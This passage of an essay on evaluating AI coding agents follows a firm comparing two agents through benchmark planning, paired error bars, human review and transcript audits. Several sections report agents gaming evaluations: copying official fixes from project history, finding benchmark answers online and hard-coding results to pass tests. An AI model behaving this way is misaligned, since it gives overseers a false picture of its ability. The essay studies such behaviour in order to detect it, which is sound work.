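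A score that is too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. A's 12-point lead on the public benchmark is some evidence that A is better at repairing well-known open-source projects, but the firm can't assume that the lead will be the same on old booking software.

### Where the argument could break

The firm then lists the steps that lead from a score to its claim, and writes beside each one the evidence that would make it give that step up:

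| What the firm has to assume | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The test tickets resemble next year's work | The firm plans to replace a large part of the software |
| Neither agent has seen the answers | An agent reproduces an old patch, or does much better on old tickets than on recent ones |
| The reviewers' verdicts are reliable | Two reviewers often disagree about the same patch |
| The difference between the agents is not luck | The margin of error is larger than the difference |
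| The firm will get the product it tested | A vendor changes the model after the test |
| A higher acceptance rate saves time | Programmers take much longer to check one agent's patches |

Doing this early helps because some evidence can't be collected afterwards. If the firm doesn't time the reviews, for example, it can't find out later whether A's patches took longer to check. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this work as a cycle, in which an evaluator who has had to narrow the claim goes through the list again.

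### Choosing the tasks

People who build benchmarks often take less care than this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the review of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those about benchmarks and language models, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' conclusions.

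Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, although nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Tasks were chosen less carefully. Only 17.1% of the papers picked any tasks at random from a defined range, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Data chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

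Most papers in the review had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish without peer review. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
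2. Measure only that, for example by checking whether models lose marks just for the format of their answers.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the work.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by holding back some tasks.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

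Bean and colleagues try these out on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its creators described it clearly, wrote new questions and ran each model several times, but they didn't analyse the models' mistakes. Models later did much worse on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though less clearly one of logical reasoning.

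Our firm draws 120 of last year's 900 tickets at random, keeping the proportions of each kind of work: 72 repairs, 36 updates of outside software and 12 small new features. Choosing tickets that already have good automatic tests would be more convenient, but these might come from the best-documented parts of the software, where an agent needs the least help. A programmer reads every ticket to check that it describes the work fairly. Before each run, the firm deletes the project's later history so that the agents can't find the original patch there.

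Both agents attempt all 120 tickets, because comparing them on the same work reduces the role of luck. If *n* is the number of tickets and *d* is the share on which only one of the two agents succeeds, the 95% margin of error for a small difference between them is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

If *d* is 30%, the margin is about 10 percentage points. It would be about 13 points if each agent had its own 120 tickets and succeeded on half of them. To halve the 10-point margin, the firm would need 480 tickets, and its programmers would have to review 720 more patches. At 15 minutes each, that would cost another €10,800, as much as the difference in price for a year, so the firm settles for 120 tickets.

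Larger evaluators can sometimes use a more elaborate statistical model to estimate uncertainty more precisely from the same data. NIST analysed the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that such a model could often give more precise estimates than current techniques.

The firm also has to decide how to run the agents. The International Network recommends always marking every model's answers by the same criteria, but says prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to see each model at its best. The firm lets each vendor recommend settings, since it would follow that advice after buying the product, but doesn't show the vendors any tickets.

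### Measures that fail in different ways

The firm could mark all the patches with its automatic tests in an afternoon, but those tests can't detect unreadable code. The International Network warns that evaluators who decide to automate the marking are then drawn towards whatever a machine can mark. It advises them to check the automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, goes further and has organisations combine several tests chosen to suit their own goals.

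So the firm's programmers will also review all 240 patches, without knowing which agent wrote them. They will review 20 patches by their colleagues too, so that the firm can allow for how strict its reviewers are, as METR did with its maintainers. A second programmer will review 40 of the agents' patches to measure how often two reviewers agree. The 300 reviews will take 75 hours and cost €4,500.

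Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives another reason to use reviewers. Many older benchmarks consisted of written questions that were easy to mark, took experts a few hours, and were still too hard for AI. The best models now do so well on such questions that Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. One option is to accept answers that are hard to mark and borrow a practice in which people already judge each other's work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Code review is a similar practice among programmers.

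An evaluation can also use problems that nobody has solved, such as Epoch AI's open mathematics questions. These are hard to find, and the results may not reduce to a simple percentage. But each task becomes "a valuable case study in its own right", and a solution may be useful whichever model finds it. The firm adds five faults that its own programmers have failed to fix. Five are too few to compare the agents, so they won't count towards the acceptance rates, but the programmers will read the transcripts of all ten attempts.

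Evaluators can instead keep ordinary tasks secret, but then somebody has to keep writing new ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. The firm can get new tasks with little effort because its customers send in tickets every day.

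### Testing people with the product

All of these tests leave out the person who will use the agent. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a system can do in use, because they favour tasks that people can specify precisely, mark automatically and run cheaply.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes "centaur evaluations", which score a person and an AI system together. If *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes of human time, the team's performance with a given model is:

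*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

An evaluator compares the person alone, *f*(0, *L*), the model alone, *f*(*K*, 0), and the two together. Suppose model A alone completes 50 of 100 tickets and model B alone completes 45. When a programmer spends ten minutes on each ticket, A's total rises to 60 and B's to 70, because B explains its changes more clearly. The firm should prefer B if its programmers can spare ten minutes per ticket, and A if they can't. The lab accepts that such tests cost more and are harder to reproduce than ordinary benchmarks. It is still preparing its own tests, so it can't yet show how often adding a person changes which model does better.

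Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, also want to measure what people do with AI systems. They cite a workplace study in which employees using AI took on more tasks and had busier, more fragmented days, although a benchmark might have led their employers to expect time savings. A pilot in one workplace can reveal such effects, but its findings are hard to compare with those from elsewhere.

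Schwartz and Waters propose FRAME, which falls between a benchmark and a pilot. Thousands of remote participants would use commercial AI systems in realistic scenarios and report when they changed an answer, worked around it or gave up. Researchers would also run the same scenarios as scripted conversations with no participants. If the system did well in the scripted conversations but participants kept giving up, researchers would know to look for the problem in how people use it. Schwartz and Waters have published a plan but no results, so we can't tell how well FRAME predicts what happens in a workplace. Participants would also be doing stand-in tasks, so a firm would still have to learn how well the product works for its own staff.

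Our firm therefore plans a two-week pilot with 40 new tickets, each randomly assigned to A or B. The programmers will use a timer, because METR's trial showed how badly people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time.

The pilot won't show which agent is faster, though. A's higher price equals the cost of 12 minutes of a programmer's time per ticket. If the time per ticket has a standard deviation of two hours, 20 tickets per agent give a margin of error of about 75 minutes. The firm would need more than 700 tickets per agent to reduce the margin to 12 minutes. It still runs the pilot to look for problems that the other tests can't reveal, such as patches so long that reviewers stop reading them properly.

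### Is the planning worth the time?

Vendors may release new versions before a careful evaluation ends, so the plan should be in proportion to the decision. The laboratory manager who can reverse her choice next week might just write down her claim and the result that would change her mind. The ferry firm is committing itself for a year, so two afternoons of planning are reasonable, and most of the cost comes from the reviews. It can also reuse the procedure for the next contract, with new tickets.

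The more serious objection is that a planning checklist can become a target too. The surrogation experiments give us reason to expect this, as do auditors who mistake a completed checklist for a good audit. Benchmark creators could appear to follow all eight of Bean and colleagues' recommendations by adding a narrow definition, some error bars and a paragraph on limitations, without changing the test. FRAME could have a similar problem. Schwartz and Waters don't want its indicators to become targets, but they plan to publish some of them regularly, and vendors will want their results to look good.

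Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation, but they ask creators to publish the completed checklist with a reason for each item they skipped. Giving a false reason is harder than ticking a box falsely, though people can copy reasons from one paper to the next. Salaudeen and colleagues say that "validity is not a checklist", and recommend that developers, outside experts and the people responsible for the risks review the evidence together.

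Showing the plan to someone who wants a different result probably helps most. At the firm, the senior programmer prefers B and looks for ways the director could favour A without breaking any rule. She notices that he could wait for the results and then drop tickets that A had failed, calling them unfair. They agree to exclude tickets only before the agents run.

There is little direct evidence that such planning leads to better decisions. Bean and colleagues counted how many benchmarks followed good practices, but didn't test whether those benchmarks were better guides to real use. The best argument for planning is that it would have prevented some known mistakes. For example, no answer to Anthropic's survey of 16 employees could have shown that the risk was low. The survey's designers would probably have noticed this if they had first written down what a reassuring result would look like.

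### Before the scores arrive

Finally, the firm records what it will do with each possible result. Otherwise, the director might see A ahead by six points and only then decide that six is enough.

The firm will buy A if the programmers accept A's patches on at least 10 percentage points more tickets than B's, and B otherwise. With a margin of error of 10 points, the firm could easily pick the wrong agent. But this is most likely when the true difference is close to 10 points, and then the mistake costs little, because each point away from 10 is worth only €1,080 a year.

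The firm also lists three findings that would make it stop and investigate before applying the rule:

- The automatic tests and the reviewers put different agents ahead.
- The pilot reveals a regular burden that the acceptance rates don't capture.
- A transcript shows an agent tampering with the tests or using data without permission.

Everyone involved then predicts the result. If they all expected the same one, and it pointed to the same purchase, the test might not be worth running. The predictions will also show later whose judgement was better on this question, although one result can't show much about anyone's judgement in general. Here they are in percentage points, with a minus sign where someone expects B to lead:

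| | A's lead on the automatic tests | A's lead with the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The director, who has read the public scores | 12 | 12 |
| The senior programmer, who has tried both agents | 10 | −5 |
| The newest programmer, who has tried neither | 5 | 5 |

The director expects the public benchmark's 12-point gap to carry over to the firm's own software. The senior programmer agrees that A will pass more tests, but thinks that it rewrites far more code than necessary and that her colleagues will send many of its patches back. They date the page, give a copy to the firm's accountant, and start both agents on the first ticket.

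## How should a result be read once the score is in?

While its programmers review patches, the ferry firm rechecks the public benchmark that had impressed its director. Each vendor had measured its own score, the 82% or the 70%, in its own harness. The firm runs both agents on the benchmark's 500 programming tasks in the same harness, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to three. A solves 360 tasks (72%) and B solves 345 (69%).

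### Is the lead more than luck?

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 320 | 40 |
| A fails | 25 | 115 |

The agents did equally well on 435 tasks, so A's lead comes from the other 65, of which A won 40 and B won 25. With a slightly different set of tasks, the split could easily have been 35 to 30.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to calculate the role of luck. Miller, who works at Anthropic, complained that the industry prints the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead means anything. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones, and recommends comparing two models question by question. Let *D* be 1 on a task that only A solves, −1 on a task that only B solves, and 0 on the rest. With *n* tasks:

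paired standard error = √(Var(*D*) ÷ *n*)

The variance of *D* is 65 ÷ 500 − 0.03², or about 0.129, so the standard error is √(0.129 ÷ 500), or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the 3-point lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.2 to 6.2 points, which just includes zero.

With only the two percentages, the firm would have had to treat them as separate samples, giving a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from −2.7 to 8.7. Pairing removes the luck that both agents share, such as an unusually easy batch of tasks. Pairing needs no extra runs, but a buyer can't do it with a leaderboard that gives only totals.

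An interval that just includes zero doesn't show that the agents are equal. A is still probably a little better at tasks like these. But the firm worked out earlier that A has to lead by 10 points to be worth its higher price, and the whole interval lies below that. If A's lead on the firm's own tickets is similar, A will be too expensive even if the lead is real.

In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a true 3-point difference 80% of the time. With the firm's slightly noisier results, it would need about 1,130. Running each agent several times also helps, because an agent may solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt. In another of Miller's examples, two answers per question reduce the variance of a model's score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For HumanEval, a set of 164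 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (December 2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points, and at 1 to 2 points when researchers also average over repeated answers.

Miller's simple formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for related questions, the standard error of one real result tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Coding tasks from the same project can also be related.

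The interval also depends on what the firm wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider pool is less certain, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions without differing clearly on the pool. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that ferry bookings are a different sort of work from what the benchmark tests.

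A leaderboard of nine models implies 36 comparisons between pairs. Even if all nine were equally good, we would expect one or two comparisons to look significant at the usual 5% level. When Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for this in a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a set of college-level questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer significant. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method so that researchers can analyse any number of models together. One error bar per model isn't enough, because the uncertainty of a comparison depends on how often the two models succeed on the same questions.

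### How the agents won their points

The firm's programmers then read the transcripts of the 65 tasks that only one agent solved. In 12 of A's 40 wins, A had tried and failed to write a fix, then found the official one in the project's later history. The firm had deleted that history from its own tickets but had forgotten to do so for the benchmark. If the firm counts these 12 as failures, A has solved 348 tasks and B 345. A's lead falls to 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 3.5.

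Someone could object that a programmer who finds an existing fix has done the job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss this "a win is a win" argument in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. Nobody has written fixes for the firm's future tickets, so the firm should count the 12 as failures. A company that mostly copies known repairs from open-source projects could reasonably count them as successes.

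Agents have taken similar shortcuts in real evaluations. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000. They then used language models to search some of the transcripts for particular behaviours. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On two other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

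The transcripts also showed failures that weren't the agents' fault. On three benchmarks, agents hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues also had to discard all their results from one harness for an airline customer-service test, because the harness's instructions included real examples from the benchmark. They discovered this only after paying for the runs.

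Some failures are much worse than others. An agent that gives up on booking a flight and one that pays with the wrong credit card both score zero.

Our firm therefore looks at what B's failures have in common. Of the 28 tasks that A solved honestly and B didn't, 16 come from one charting library, which supplied 60 of the 500 tasks. B had no way to look at the charts it drew. The firm's booking system draws no charts, and B leads on the other 440 tasks.

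| How the firm counts | A solves | B solves | A's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first scored, 500 tasks | 360 | 345 | 3.0 (−0.2 to 6.2) |
| Copied fixes count as failures | 348 | 345 | 0.6 (−2.3 to 3.5) |
| Chart tasks also left out, 440 tasks | 308 | 319 | −2.5 (−5.1 to 0.1) |

The last row deserves the least trust because the firm noticed the pattern after seeing the results. Anyone who sorts 500 tasks in enough ways will find a group on which their preferred agent does badly. It is better for the firm to treat the pattern as a guess and check it on its own tickets.

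### Checking the tasks too

Kirgis and colleagues examined the same airline test and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as an official answer that broke the airline's own policy. They measured how often an agent succeeded on a task in all five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average for 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. This is close to the doubling that would occur if no agent ever succeeded five times on a faulty task. However, the team had developed its method by looking at tasks that nearly every agent had failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but can miss those that are too lenient.

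A model can now do much of this checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged 25.7% of them as having a major fault, meaning one serious enough to make the task unsolvable. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where marking is often complicated.

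People reviewed 56 of the major faults, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. In a separate check with an earlier model, the audit found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently decided to fix. So an automated audit raises some false alarms and misses some real faults, but it gives people a useful list of tasks to check. It is also cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes a similar tool, puts the cost of auditing 50 complex biology tasks at under $15.

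The firm can start with the 65 tasks that separate the agents. A fault that makes both agents fail a task lowers both scores but doesn't change the gap between them.

Ganhotra wants every published score to come with such findings, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report what reviewers found and removed, any test requirements missing from the task descriptions, and the steps taken against leaks. It would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Companies would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks.

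AI companies already disclose a little of this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it noted evidence of memorization beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. But a reader can't tell from either note how much the score would change without the memorized tasks. The firm's three-row table does show its director how much the score changes without the copied fixes. A full trail could expose private tasks, though, so Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access to the transcripts.

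### Who reads the transcripts?

Reading transcripts can itself introduce bias. If the firm had read only A's wins, the only possible change would have been a lower score for A. Its programmers therefore asked the same questions about B's 25 wins and found no copied fixes.

They also have to consider the 320 tasks that both agents solved, because discounting a copied fix there would lower A's total too. If they read 60 of A's transcripts at random and found no copying, the true rate could still be about 5%, or 16 tasks, which is more than A's remaining lead of three. So the firm searches every transcript for the commands that open a project's history. The search finds no more copying, but it would miss an agent that reached the history in an unexpected way.

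Most evaluators have too many transcripts to read, so they use models to read them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 which agents had cheated. The two models agreed on 93.6% of the runs. People also judged 25 cases, mostly chosen because they were difficult, and each model matched the human verdict on only 19. The models agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, but people disagreed with them on 5 of the 23. The models are probably more accurate on ordinary cases, but their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

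Models judge transcripts more reliably when the question is narrow. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of several models with those of three people who labelled each of 200 cases. The models agreed strongly with people on specific checks, such as one about the files an agent had read, but struggled to say whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long transcript. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds that models comparing two transcripts may prefer the longer one, or fail to notice that an agent used a tool that doesn't exist.

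The choice of reader also adds uncertainty that ordinary error bars leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounted for the effects of changing the model or the question's wording. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding more transcripts shrinks the usual error bar but doesn't remove the reader's bias.

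Kirgis and colleagues accept that models make mistakes when reading transcripts, but argue that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They recommend writing precise criteria and checking the model's labels against people's on transcripts not used to develop the criteria. How accurate the labels must be depends on their purpose. An evaluator checking whether an agent deleted a database can tolerate false alarms, since people can check the few cases a model flags. An evaluator measuring how often agents cheat has to worry as much about missed cases as about false alarms. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller procedure with example code.

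### From the results to a choice

The reviews of the firm's own 120 tickets are now complete. A's patches passed the automatic tests on 87 tickets and B's on 79, a lead of 6.7 percentage points for A. But the reviewers accepted 61 of A's patches and 66 of B's, which puts A 4.2 points behind. The paired interval for the difference in acceptance rates (A minus B) runs from −13.2 to 4.9 points.

The firm had agreed to stop and investigate if the agent that scored highest on the tests was not the one the reviewers ranked first. It now needs to judge several kinds of evidence without letting one affect how it judges the others. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend dividing such a decision into separate aspects, having people assess each one independently, and leaving any overall view until the end.

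Kahneman had used an early form of this procedure to interview recruits for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers rated six traits one at a time and only then gave an overall impression. The sum of the ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old free-form interviews had. The final impression did about as well as the sum, so intuition was useful once the interviewers had rated each trait separately. This evidence is about choosing soldiers, and there seems to be no published test of the procedure on a choice between AI systems.

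The director and the two programmers each rate the agents on every line of this table, without discussing it first:

| Aspect | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs accepted, of 72 | 36 | 43 |
| Updates accepted, of 36 | 17 | 18 |
| New features accepted, of 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Old unsolved faults fixed, of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Patches that passed the tests but not the review | 29 | 15 |

All three rate B higher on repairs and A higher on old faults. They differ on new features, but 12 tickets are too few to show much. The reviewers' notes explain the last line. The reviewers rejected 17 of those 29 patches from A because A had rewritten code unrelated to the ticket.

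The senior programmer expected A to trail B by five points with the reviewers, which was close, while the director expected A to lead by 12. The newest programmer's prediction was the closest on the automatic tests. The senior programmer had tried both agents, so she might have recognised their styles when she reviewed patches. The firm recalculates the result without her reviews, and B still leads. In the two-week pilot, the firm found no regular burden that would change its conclusion.

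The rule agreed in advance therefore applies, and it favours B. Even at the top of the interval, A's lead would be 4.9 points, about half the lead needed to justify its price.

The director still prefers A because it repaired a fault that had annoyed customers for three years. He may overrule the result, but he has to write down a specific reason that others can check, and how much the benefit would have to be worth to justify the exception. People who can overrule a formula tend to do so too often, and a written record lets the firm count later how many of its exceptions were right. A costs €10,800 more a year, and a 4.2-point disadvantage would cost about €4,500 in programmers' time, so A's ability to repair old faults would have to be worth about €15,300 a year. The firm already has A's patch for that fault, so the director signs the contract for B.

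They also record what would change their minds:

- A's price falls by more than €15,300 a year.
- New features become a large part of the work, in which case the firm will test both agents on more of them.
- Programmers accept fewer than 45% of B's patches over the first 225 tickets. If the true rate were still 55%, this would almost never happen by chance.

The firm can't leave the contract early, but it can give B fewer tickets and start looking for a replacement.

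### When to retire a benchmark

A benchmark is no longer useful for a decision when its noise and remaining faults are larger than the differences that matter. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises anyone testing the most advanced models to check for saturation before choosing a benchmark. By this standard, SWE-bench Verified was a poor way to rank the best models well before OpenAI gave it up. It might still show whether a small, cheap model can fix simple bugs, because such models score far below the ceiling.

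Repairing a flawed benchmark is sometimes better than retiring it. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed changes to 22 of its tasks, and Wang and colleagues hope such maintenance will become routine. After a repair, somebody has to rerun the older models, or an easier test will look like progress. Leaked answers are harder to fix, since nobody can remove them from models that have already learned them.

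Companies have a reason to keep a benchmark going when they lead it and to call it broken when a rival leads. Maintainers could reduce this problem by announcing in advance what would make them retire the benchmark, such as an audit that confirms faults in more than a tenth of the tasks. When they retire it, they should publish their verdict on every task, because little about the benchmark still needs to be kept secret. OpenAI didn't do this for either version of SWE-bench.

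The ferry firm will retire its 120 tickets if a vendor gets hold of them or if the firm replaces the booking software. Otherwise, it will reuse 30 of them next year alongside 90 new ones to check for contamination.
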